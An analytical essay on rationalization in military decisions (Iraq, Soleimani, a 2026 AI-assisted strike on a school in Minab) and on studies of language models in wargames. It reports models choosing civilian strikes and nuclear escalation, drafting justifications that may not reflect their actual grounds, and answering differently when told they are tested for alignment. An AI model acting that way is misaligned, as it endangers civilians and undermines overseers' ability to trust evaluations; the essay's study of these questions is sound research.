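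### The invasion of Iraq

When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, their main public reason was that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons afterwards, found no stockpiles.

The best-known document is the Downing Street memo, the minutes of a meeting that Tony Blair held with ministers and officials on 23 July 2002, eight months before the invasion of Iraq. Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just been to Washington. According to the minutes, taken by Blair's aide Matthew Rycroft, Dearlove reported that President Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and justify this by the combination of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Jack Straw, the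 foreign secretary, thought the case was thin. He proposed giving Saddam an ultimatum to let UN weapons inspectors back in, which would also help to justify force legally.

After the Sunday Times published the memo in 2005, Blair denied that anyone had fixed the facts. Bush denied that he had already decided to use force, and both men pointed out that they had gone to the United Nations after the meeting.

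The memo is weaker evidence than it seems, because its most famous line is a British aide's summary of an intelligence chief's impression of what Americans were thinking. The same minutes record a question about what would happen if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction on the first day of the war, which suggests that people at the meeting believed he had them. But leaders can believe a threat is real and still go to war for some other reason.

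Nobody can say exactly when the decision to invade Iraq was made, so it is hard to tell whether the stated reason came before or after it. American officials talked about Iraqi weapons long before March 2003, so the reason did precede the invasion itself. But if Bush had made up his mind by July 2002, much of the detailed public case came after the decision, including the British government's dossier of September 2002 and Colin Powell's presentation to the Security Council in February 2003.

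Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry saw far more of the British record. *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) concluded that Britain joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarming Iraq, and that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty the intelligence did not justify. The inquiry also published a note to Bush that Blair sent five days after the July meeting and began with "I will be with you, whatever." But it found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the September dossier. Blair replied that he had acted in good faith, had not misled Parliament and would make the same decision again with the same information.

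Even a good record can leave out the grounds for a decision. In the week before the invasion, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, asked Blair to confirm that he believed Iraq had committed further breaches of its UN obligations, because the legal case depended on it. Blair's office did so the next day. Chilcot could not establish what grounds Blair had relied on, although the record dated the confirmation.

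Critics of the Iraq war often mention how many reasons its supporters gave. Devon Largio, then a student at the University of Illinois, counted 27 in *Uncovering the Rationales for the War on Iraq* (2004), 23 of which originated with the Bush administration. All 27 date from between 12 September 2001 and 11 October 2002, before the invasion, so her count does not show officials inventing new reasons as old ones failed. A long list can also mean that different people wanted the same war for different reasons. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told an interviewer in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason everyone could agree on. He also named terrorism and Saddam's treatment of the Iraqi people as concerns. A government like this may have no single reason for going to war, so an investigator has to ask which reasons each participant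 needed to support it.

A BBC interviewer asked Tony Blair in 2009 whether he would still have gone ahead with the invasion of Iraq had he known it had no weapons of mass destruction. He said he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam, but would have had to use different arguments. Bush had said in October 2004, after the search for weapons had failed, that the invasion was right because Saddam kept the knowledge and intent to make them. These statements suggest that neither man's support for the war depended on actual stockpiles. But both men were speaking after the invasion, and people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. The weapons may have mattered more to the House of Commons, which approved the war by 412 votes to 149 in March 2003. Without the weapons argument, Blair might have wanted the war but lacked the votes.

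The case is an imperfect example of an under-determined decision. Many lawyers regard the invasion as illegal, and if they are right, it was never one of the acceptable options.

### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Soleimani near Baghdad airport. He commanded the Quds Force, which runs the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A week earlier a rocket attack had killed an American contractor in Iraq, and on 31 December a crowd had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad.

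In its first statement, the Pentagon said that Soleimani was developing plans to attack Americans and that the strike would deter future attacks. President Trump then said that Soleimani had been plotting "imminent and sinister attacks". Over the next ten days, officials struggled to explain what was imminent. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said the government did not know precisely when or where the attacks would have happened. Trump said he believed the targets were four embassies. Mark Esper, the defense secretary, said he had seen no specific evidence about four embassies, though he shared Trump's belief that embassies were probably targets. On 13 January Trump insisted that the threat had been imminent but added that "it doesn't really matter because of his horrible past!"

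The administration emphasised different reasons in its formal notices. On 8 January it told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence after an escalating series of attacks by Iran and Iranian-backed militias, and to deter more. Its first notice to Congress was classified. In an unclassified memorandum in February, it again cited the past attacks and the need for deterrence. It relied on the president's constitutional powers and Congress's 2002 authorization for war with Iraq as legal authority. The administration did not claim in either public document that a particular attack was imminent. Eliot Engel, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed that the president's public justification was false. William Barr, the attorney general, had already called the question of imminence "something of a red herring", since Soleimani's campaign of attacks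 was continuing.

Officials cited deterrence in their first statement and claimed within a day that an attack was imminent, so the timing does not discredit either reason. But the administration weakened the claim of imminence by leaving it out when it had to justify the strike formally. A letter pleading self-defence would be an obvious place to mention an imminent attack. Officials may have omitted it to protect their sources, but Pompeo and Trump had no such reason to give vague and conflicting descriptions of an attack they had already announced.

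News reports leave unclear whether Trump would have ordered the strike without an imminent threat. NBC News reported that seven months earlier he had approved killing Soleimani if Iranian aggression killed an American, but had kept the final decision for himself. The contractor's death met this condition. But according to the New York Times, Trump at first rejected the strike after that death, chose to bomb a militia instead, and changed his mind only after the attack on the embassy. If both reports are right, the contractor's death was not enough. Either the embassy attack or new intelligence that arrived around the same time made the difference, and outsiders cannot tell which.

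The New York Times also reported that officers had put the killing on Trump's list of options partly to make the other options look moderate. Staff can influence a decision by choosing which options to present, whether or not they use software.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) puts the deaths at over 170. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, but a fence put up some time between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence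 Fails* notes that its use as a school was visible in commercial satellite images.

Satellite images and missile fragments support the basic account independently of the American government. American officials have confirmed that AI helped select targets in the campaign as a whole. Klare cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program built by Palantir, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

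Most of what the public knows about this strike comes from unnamed officials, who told reporters that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and that Central Command, which ran the campaign, took its coordinates from that outdated entry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, adds that some staff relied too heavily on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

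Whether Maven proposed the school as a target is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that it did. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the version of Maven that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know whether or how the military used the model to select targets in Iran. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials said that people had supplied the outdated information. That would explain the error, but not who or what put the building on the target list.

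A UN fact-finding mission gave another account in September. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it. Both accounts could be true if the old entry made the building look military and the report about the commander made the strike urgent. But they give different reasons for the strike, and only the file officers approved could show which reason they had at the time.

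The American government's account of the attack on the school has changed. Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but it is unclear whether anyone had told him. In June he said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said people make the final decisions about what to attack. In October the Pentagon said its investigation was still under way, while The Straits Times reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. Both houses of Congress were considering bills to force their release.

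The evidence so far suggests a factual mistake followed by denial and delay, rather than rationalization. If the leaks are right, the belief that the building was military led to the attack, and officers would have removed the school from the target list had they known what it was. When that belief proved false, officials did not offer a new military reason. Trump changed his account of who was responsible, and the Pentagon has said very little. An investigator who looks for a series of new reasons will find none if officials stay silent.

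A school full of children was not an acceptable target, so the choice of target was not under-determined. The government had more discretion over how fast to attack. The officials in the Bloomberg account said the order for an overwhelming first assault had cut the time available to check targets, and they also mentioned earlier cuts to civilian-protection staff. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* claims that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. That depends on how many people do the checking and when they start. If one check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, and 63 analysts could finish them in a single eight-hour shift. A school building does not move, so they could also have checked it weeks earlier. A smaller or later assault would have left more time for checks but given Iran longer to prepare. Officials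 could have defended several ways of balancing these concerns, but under any of them the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

### What the law does with later reasons

When a commander's decision turns out badly, he may honestly explain it by citing beliefs that proved false. The leading precedent is General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded German forces in northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army, so he forced the people of Finnmark to leave and had their houses destroyed to deny the enemy shelter. The large-scale pursuit never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg held that the destruction had not been necessary, but it acquitted him on this charge because conditions as they appeared to him were enough for him to "honestly conclude" that urgent military necessity required it. The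 tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

Under the Rendulic standard, courts judge commanders on the information they had when they decided. Without this standard, a court would punish officers for bad luck. A colonel whose scouts reported an enemy reserve may have decided reasonably even if there was none. But a commander who had no such report can also claim afterwards that he feared a reserve. A court can't tell the two apart by the outcome, so it needs scouting reports, maps and orders from before the attack. At Rendulic's trial, the judges considered the strength of the Soviet troops and the land and sea routes open to them.

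Just Security explains that American doctrine accepts a good-faith belief that a target is lawful only if the belief is reasonable. An officer who relies on an old database entry for a fixed building without checking recent images may be sincere and still fail in his duty to verify the target. Armies have had reason to know about this danger since 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

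Lawyers disagree about how serious the failure at Minab was. Just Security argues that the known facts fall well short of a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which requires intent and knowledge, and that a court martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic. The UN mission called the strike a war crime because, in its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The Asser Institute similarly argues that the result was so foreseeable that the planners could hardly deny having accepted the risk. They disagree partly about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime and partly about what the planners knew, and an email from January warning about the school would settle much of the latter.

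International courts also use the timing of a government's reasons as evidence. The UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a missing report may indicate that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States argued that it had attacked Iranian platforms partly because Iran used them for military purposes. The court noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but apparently never about military activity on the platforms. In the court's view, this did not suggest that the United States had seen attacking them as necessary.

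However, under the Rendulic standard, courts test whether a commander could reasonably have decided as he did. They do not generally need to establish which of several lawful considerations led him to the decision. If plans A and B for taking a town are both lawful and the colonel chooses A to win a promotion, a court that finds A reasonable on the information he had may never learn of that motive. Courts will therefore often miss rationalization in under-determined decisions.

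### What machine logs would add

Software can keep a much more detailed record than a staff officer taking notes. A log could record when the system recommended a target, which software version and data it used, what appeared on the screen, and who clicked to approve. Such records might settle several of the disputes about Minab.

| Question about Minab | What a complete log could show | What it would leave open |
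|---|---|---|
| Did Maven propose the school? | Whether the system or a person first added the site, and when | Why a person who added it thought it important |
| Did officers rely on outdated data? | The date of each database entry and image in the file | Whether they noticed the dates |
| Did they believe a commander was there? | Whether the file contained that report before the attack | Whether they would have attacked without it |
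| Did anyone reconsider after the first missile? | Whether new information arrived and whether anyone opened it | What that person made of it |

The gaps in the last column are about why people acted. An approval four seconds after the recommendation appeared looks careless, but the officer may have studied the same target the night before. An officer who kept the page open for ten minutes might have been reading carefully or talking on the telephone about something else. The Chilcot inquiry had the same difficulty because Blair's office in 2003 recorded the prime minister's view about Iraq's breaches but not the grounds for it. A system could require officers to type a reason before approving, which would at least give the entry a reliable date, but with 1,000 targets waiting, many would probably type the same few words each time.

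Software that writes the reasons creates a further problem. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Claude helps Maven rank targets and drafts legal justifications for each strike. Such a justification is written before the launch, so it would look contemporaneous to an investigator who checked only its date. But the approving officer may never have read it, and the model may have written it to fit a ranking it had produced on other grounds. An inquiry would need to establish who wrote the text and whether the officer opened it.

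A machine is easier to investigate than a person in one respect, because an inquiry can often rerun a program with one input changed, whereas it cannot rerun a colonel's decision with the enemy reserve removed. Engineers could change only the school's entry from "military" to "civilian" and see whether the site dropped off the target list. If the model varies its answers at random, they could run it 100 times with each label and compare the results. Armies and suppliers would have to preserve the version of the model and the data used for the original recommendation. Responsible Statecraft objects that nobody, including the developers, can reconstruct how such a model reached a particular answer, but the inquiry only has to see whether the answer changes. The result would explain the machine's recommendation but not why the officer accepted it.

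Logs could also make it harder to decide what information a commander had. Under the Rendulic standard, a report that nobody had sent him did not count against him. If a program can search every connected database in seconds, a court may decide that all their contents were available to him. The analyst's 2019 note was reportedly in an unconnected system, so the officers at Central Command may have had no practical way to find it. That would help their defence, but the organization that kept the systems apart would have more to explain.

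None of this helps outsiders if the government keeps the logs secret. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon has not published the interviews or any record to compare them with.

### Which decisions get investigated

Iraq, Soleimani and Minab are well documented because people disputed them. Inquiries, leaks and lawsuits follow decisions that went wrong or looked dishonest, so these cases are weak evidence of how often leaders and commanders rationalize. Suppose officers rationalize 100 of 1,000 decisions and explain the rest honestly. If inquiries examine 10 per cent of the rationalized decisions and 1 per cent of the others, they examine ten rationalized decisions and nine honestly explained ones. Rationalized decisions would then make up more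 than half of those investigated but only a tenth of the total. The bias could also go the other way, since a convincing rationalization may prevent anyone from asking for an inquiry.

Two of the decisions were also made by presidents and prime ministers, who have to think about speechwriters, lawyers and voters. A captain choosing between two routes has fewer audiences, and usually no one writes down what he says.

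An army could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of strikes, including successful ones that nobody complained about, and comparing officers' earlier notes with their later explanations. If each review took one person two days, a team of four would need about 100 working days to complete 200 reviews. The reviewers would need access to classified files, and the army would have to let them publish the totals even if they were embarrassing.

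## How much experts and AI models disagree about the same case

If the facts, the law and the orders often leave a military decision open, competent people should often decide the same case differently. Records of real strikes can't show whether they would, because two commanders don't independently decide the same strike. But researchers can give one hypothetical case to hundreds of people, or to a language model hundreds of times.

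### How many civilians an attack may kill

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of how people apply the rule of proportionality. The researchers recruited 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) gives the cases and figures in full.

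Each participant read two cases in random order. In both, a country is two weeks into a war against an unjust invader and has a chance to bomb a military target beside a densely populated area. The chance will probably be gone tomorrow, and no attack that does less harm would achieve the same thing. In one case, the target is the invader's general headquarters, whose destruction would have considerable strategic value. In the other, it is a fairly small air base of tactical value.

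Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then judged the civilian deaths. They could forbid the attack if it would kill any civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, name the highest number of deaths they would allow, or say they had no reasoned answer. The table covers those who named a number. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

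| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median limit | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics (66 and 69 answers) | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers (99 and 99) | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public (196 and 160) | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Averages are useless here because a few answers were enormous. The officers' average limit for the headquarters was 11,448 deaths, with a standard deviation of 100,536. A single answer of one million among the 99 would be enough to produce an average and standard deviation close to these.

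Based on the medians and middle halves, at least three quarters of the academics and officers in the table would allow the attack on the headquarters if it would kill 30 civilians. If it would kill 100, at least half of the academics would still allow it, but no more than half of the officers would.

About nine in ten academics and an even larger share of officers did agree that both targets were legitimate. Both groups chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. They seem to have understood the rule but disagreed about how many deaths it allows. Statman and colleagues considered a group reasonably united if the range of the middle half of its answers was no wider than the median answer. For the headquarters, that range was 3.6 times the median among academics and 3.4 times among officers.

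Fewer than a quarter of the academics gave a number for the headquarters, so the table is weak evidence about the rest. Each person also judged each case only once, so some of the spread may come from people who would have given a different number a week later.

### Facts, law, error and open reasons

Participants received the same description, but they may not have imagined the same facts. They read that the headquarters had considerable strategic value, but that nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the war. One officer may have pictured the attack shortening the war by a month, and another may have pictured a day of confusion. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar whose reply appears in the same volume, lists different estimates of military advantage as one cause of the spread in answers. He also blames the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions, since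 some people oppose any killing of civilians and others accept any number of civilian deaths if the advantage is large enough. To reduce the vagueness, he would express the advantage in lives saved where possible, and ask how many of one's own civilians an enemy could acceptably kill for a similar advantage.

Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar, replies that many lawyers never expected the rule to produce a number. On this view, it protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had failed to take every precaution, and that no court has convicted anyone merely because the number of deaths was excessive. If he is right, the rule's vague wording was bound to produce a wide range of numbers. Raanan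 Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that applying the rule would require a coefficient to convert military value into permitted deaths, and that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

Error explains some of the spread among academics. Their answers were affected by the order in which they read the cases, which is no reason to allow more or fewer deaths. Some participants also read that the army expected about 30 deaths, and this figure influenced academics and the public. The researchers found no such effects among officers, although a sample of this size could miss small ones. Since the officers' answers were about as widely spread, relative to their median, as the academics' answers, these errors are unlikely to be the main cause of the spread. Combat experience also made no real difference.

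American officers and academics allowed more deaths than those from other countries and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues point out that Israeli and American officers learn the same rule. Officers may therefore be following their own army's customs on some of the questions the rule leaves open, without noticing that those questions are open.

The experiment is better evidence of vague law than of open reasons. A participant who sets the limit at 50 civilian deaths thinks an attack expected to kill 100 is forbidden, so she sees no choice to make. A colleague whose limit is 200 may regard both attacking and waiting as acceptable, in which case they disagree about whether the decision is under-determined. The case for open reasons would be stronger if she accepted his limit as reasonable, but the researchers did not ask participants what they thought of other people's limits.

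The researchers conclude that armies can forbid attacks that cause plainly excessive harm, because experts can reliably identify them. They suggest that in doubtful cases a state might hold back unless its survival is at stake. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the experiment, however, expresses serious doubt that experts can give practical guidance on the rule.

### Differences between models

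In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries in wargames. Most models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both studies. Developers have since replaced the models involved, but newer tests also show large differences between models.

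Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated 90 crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law forbids, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with a score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that an army that chooses a model also chooses a level of legal and moral risk.

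More recent models still make legal mistakes. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models for compliance with the laws of war in 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 per cent, and Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on portable devices, scored 31 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. The figure for protected sites is easier to interpret, because lawyers largely agree that a hospital is protected. The figure for disproportionate force depends on where the graders set the limit, and the experts in the table above would have set it in very different places.

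Given these results, an army can't assume that an off-the-shelf model will choose acceptable options as reliably as an officer would, though the argument for delegation requires this. To know whether officers would do better, the army would need their scores on the same cases.

Models also differ in how readily they choose war. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) put GPT-4o mini in the place of a national leader considering an intervention and had it rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. He built five scenarios, modelled on different kinds of recent war, and varied seven features of each, which gave 640 versions. He ran each version 100 times, and the average score was 34.9. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. No downside of war changed the score half as much, and civilian deaths changed it least.

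The low weight on civilian deaths partly reflects the study's design. "High" military deaths meant at least 10,000 and "low" meant at most 1,000, but the low figure for civilian deaths was 5,000. A model therefore had less reason to react to the change in civilian deaths, which only doubled, than to the tenfold increase in military deaths.

Chupilkin repeated the experiment with other models. Most also responded mainly to domestic support and the chance of victory, but their average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two models can therefore respond mainly to the same factors and still disagree about whether to fight.

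In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly replaced some actions with more violent ones.

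No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, however badly it was losing. If officers would have conceded in some of those games, this agreement among the models would be evidence of a shared blind spot. Payne's study can't show whether they would have, because it had no human players.

Jensen and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and eight models chose from fixed lists of options. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of choices to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The differences were statistically significant for 27 of the 28 pairs of models. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, so agreement on one kind of decision is a poor guide to agreement on another.

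### Asking the same model again

A commander who asks a model for advice usually sees one answer, and a second request might produce a different one. Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that models changed their decisions in a simulated crisis when the researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. Jensen and colleagues measured this on a larger scale by asking every question five times, randomly shuffling the options each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

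This is less erratic than it sounds, because a model that gives its most common answer 84.5 per cent of the time on every prompt would give it all five times on only about 43 per cent of prompts. But at least four of the five answers would then agree on about 83 per cent of prompts, and in the benchmark they did so on only 67 per cent. The inconsistency must therefore be concentrated in some of the prompts or some of the models. If it is concentrated in particular scenarios, those may be the ones where the reasons don't settle the choice, or the ones whose options fit the situation badly.

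Adding one sentence to a prompt can move every model's answers in the same direction. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated its willingness to start a war in 32 situations, ten times each. He then repeated the test with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Every model's average score fell, and the overall average dropped from 20.72 to 7.29. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average dropped from 26.83 to 0.06.

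The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without it, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. Chupilkin traces the change mainly to the models responding less to success and domestic support. After he adjusted for the narrower range of scores, the overall response to civilian deaths had barely changed. An army that tells a model it is being tested may therefore measure a different trade-off from the one the model applies in use, though Chupilkin stresses that the result doesn't show that any model was deceiving its testers.

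Other changes to a question have similar effects. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) kept a fictional crisis the same and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasized coercion.

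In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game when it had no deadline. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games, and its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

Some of these changes should affect a decision. A deadline can be a good reason to act sooner, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that different answers for different countries may be strategically appropriate. In their benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and a specialist might defend that pattern. But the language in which the question is written should not affect the decision, because it cannot justify a strike.

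### Consistent answers and correct ones

Suppose 30 of 100 officers choose plan A for taking a town and the other 70 choose plan B. Three models then each receive the same case many times. If a model chooses A in a fraction *q* of its runs, two of its runs agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and one of its runs matches a randomly chosen officer's choice with probability 0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*).

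| Model | Share of runs choosing A | Chance that two runs agree | Chance of matching a random officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Always chooses B | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Varies as the officers do | 30% | 58% | 58% |

The model that always chooses A is perfectly consistent but agrees with only a minority of the officers. The model that always chooses B agrees with a randomly chosen officer 70 per cent of the time, which is more often than two randomly chosen officers agree with each other (58 per cent). Always giving the majority's answer is enough to achieve this, even without a better understanding of the town than the officers have.

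If one of two plans is best, a model that switches between them must sometimes be wrong. If both are acceptable and neither is best, the model can switch without making an error, and it needs no insight to give the same answer every time. A plan is also not correct merely because most officers chose it.

A model can still be wrong in such a case if it chooses an unacceptable option. Suppose the software also offers plan C, an unlawful bombardment of the whole town. A model that always chose C would be as consistent as the first two in the table. One that switched between A and B would look unreliable but would never choose an unlawful plan. How often a model chooses C is therefore the most important figure for an army to measure. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, Llama threatened conventional force in four runs and used it in the fifth. That may be a change between two defensible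 options, but a fifth answer recommending nuclear use would be much more serious.

Consistency also lets a commander plan around a system and makes its flaws easier to find, because an inspector can spot a flaw that appears every time more easily than one that appears once in 50 runs. But a consistent model also applies any hidden weighting to every town.

### Giving officers, lawyers and models the same cases

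The existing studies can't show whether AI models disagree more than experts do, because they measure limits on civilian deaths, willingness to invade and levels of escalation, which have no common scale. Researchers could find out by giving officers, military lawyers and current models the same set of cases. Some cases would have only one lawful option, and in others experienced commanders would expect more than one option to be acceptable. Each participant would mark every option as acceptable or unacceptable, choose one and write down the main reason for the choice. With a random sample of 200 officers, the researchers could estimate the share of officers who accept an option to within about 7 percentage points.

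Having officers mark every plan as acceptable or unacceptable shows whether they would also accept the plan they didn't choose, which the proportionality experiment did not measure. Suppose 100 officers again split 30 to 70 between plans A and B. If 85 of them mark both plans as acceptable, their disagreement is good evidence that the choice is under-determined. If only 20 do, most of them think one of the plans is wrong, and the researchers would need to find out why.

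Researchers could investigate why people disagree by giving different groups extra information. One group might learn how many lives a successful attack would probably save. If their answers then converged, they had been imagining different facts. Another group might receive a ministry's ceiling on civilian deaths, and convergence there would suggest that the law was vague. A third could read the best arguments for each side and answer again. If they then agreed, some of them had probably overlooked something. Differences that survived all of this, between people who accept each other's answers, would be hard to explain unless the reasons leave the decision open.

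The officers and lawyers would answer some of the cases again a month later, to measure how much each person's answers vary. Models would answer every case perhaps 100 times, with the options reordered, in several languages, and with and without a statement that this is a test.

Everyone would have to record their reasons before learning how the attack turned out. Some participants in the proportionality experiment read about an attack that had already killed 30 civilians. Academics and the public tended to allow more deaths in that version than when the attack had not yet happened, though the difference may have been due to chance. A participant who knows that an attack failed may also wrongly remember having doubted it.

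Recording a model's reasons before it acts does not show that they guided its choice. Payne had his models write an assessment of the situation before acting. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and in the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out cues that had affected their answers, much as shoppers choosing stockings never mentioned that position had influenced them. Researchers could test whether a stated reason affected the choice by rerunning the case without it.

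The results would apply only to the versions tested. Suppliers can change a commercial model without notice, and an army may use a version adapted for military work that behaves differently from the public one. An army that relied on such a test would have to repeat it on its own system after every update.

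## Whether an officer can answer for a machine's recommendation

Armies that use software to recommend targets or plans usually have a person approve them. If an approved strike goes wrong, an inquiry will expect that person to answer for it. Answering for a decision can mean several things, which Kozlovski separates with a civilian example. Herbert, a human-resources executive, interviews the applicants for a job, ranks them and makes the final choice. He hires Abigail and turns down April, who complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity. A panel investigates and concludes that Herbert is responsible.

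The panel may mean that Herbert deserves blame, which philosophers call accountability. He deserves blame if he knew what he was doing, had control over it and has no excuse. The panel may instead mean that he is the person who can explain or justify the rejection, which is answerability. Or it may mean that the decision expressed his values and so shows what kind of person he is, which is attributability.

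In a version of the case by Kevin Baum and colleagues (2022), Herbert rejects April because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it because it is accredited, and he doesn't notice the bias because it gives no reasons. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of these senses, because he did not know he was discriminating, he can explain only why he followed the system, and the bias was not his.

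Herbert may still deserve blame for agreeing to decide about people's livelihoods with a system that gives no reasons. He could have asked how often it rejected Black women compared with other applicants. An army can make the same mistake by relying on a certificate when it buys targeting software.

### What an officer has to understand

The tracing condition of meaningful human control is meant to prevent such gaps. According to Kozlovski, the framework deliberately leaves open how much the responsible person must understand about the system. Knowing how the system usually behaves may be enough, or the person may need expert knowledge of how it works inside.

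Whether an officer can answer for a machine's recommendation probably depends on the kind of responsibility. Suppose a colonel's software recommends plan A, the faster of two plans for taking a town. The colonel knows that the software's travel-time estimates are usually right to within an hour, and that it overlooks a group of civilians in about one town in 20. He can then judge whether relying on it would be reckless, so an inquiry could fairly blame him if he ignored the risk. But he could not explain why plan A was better than plan B unless he also knew how the software had weighed speed against civilian safety.

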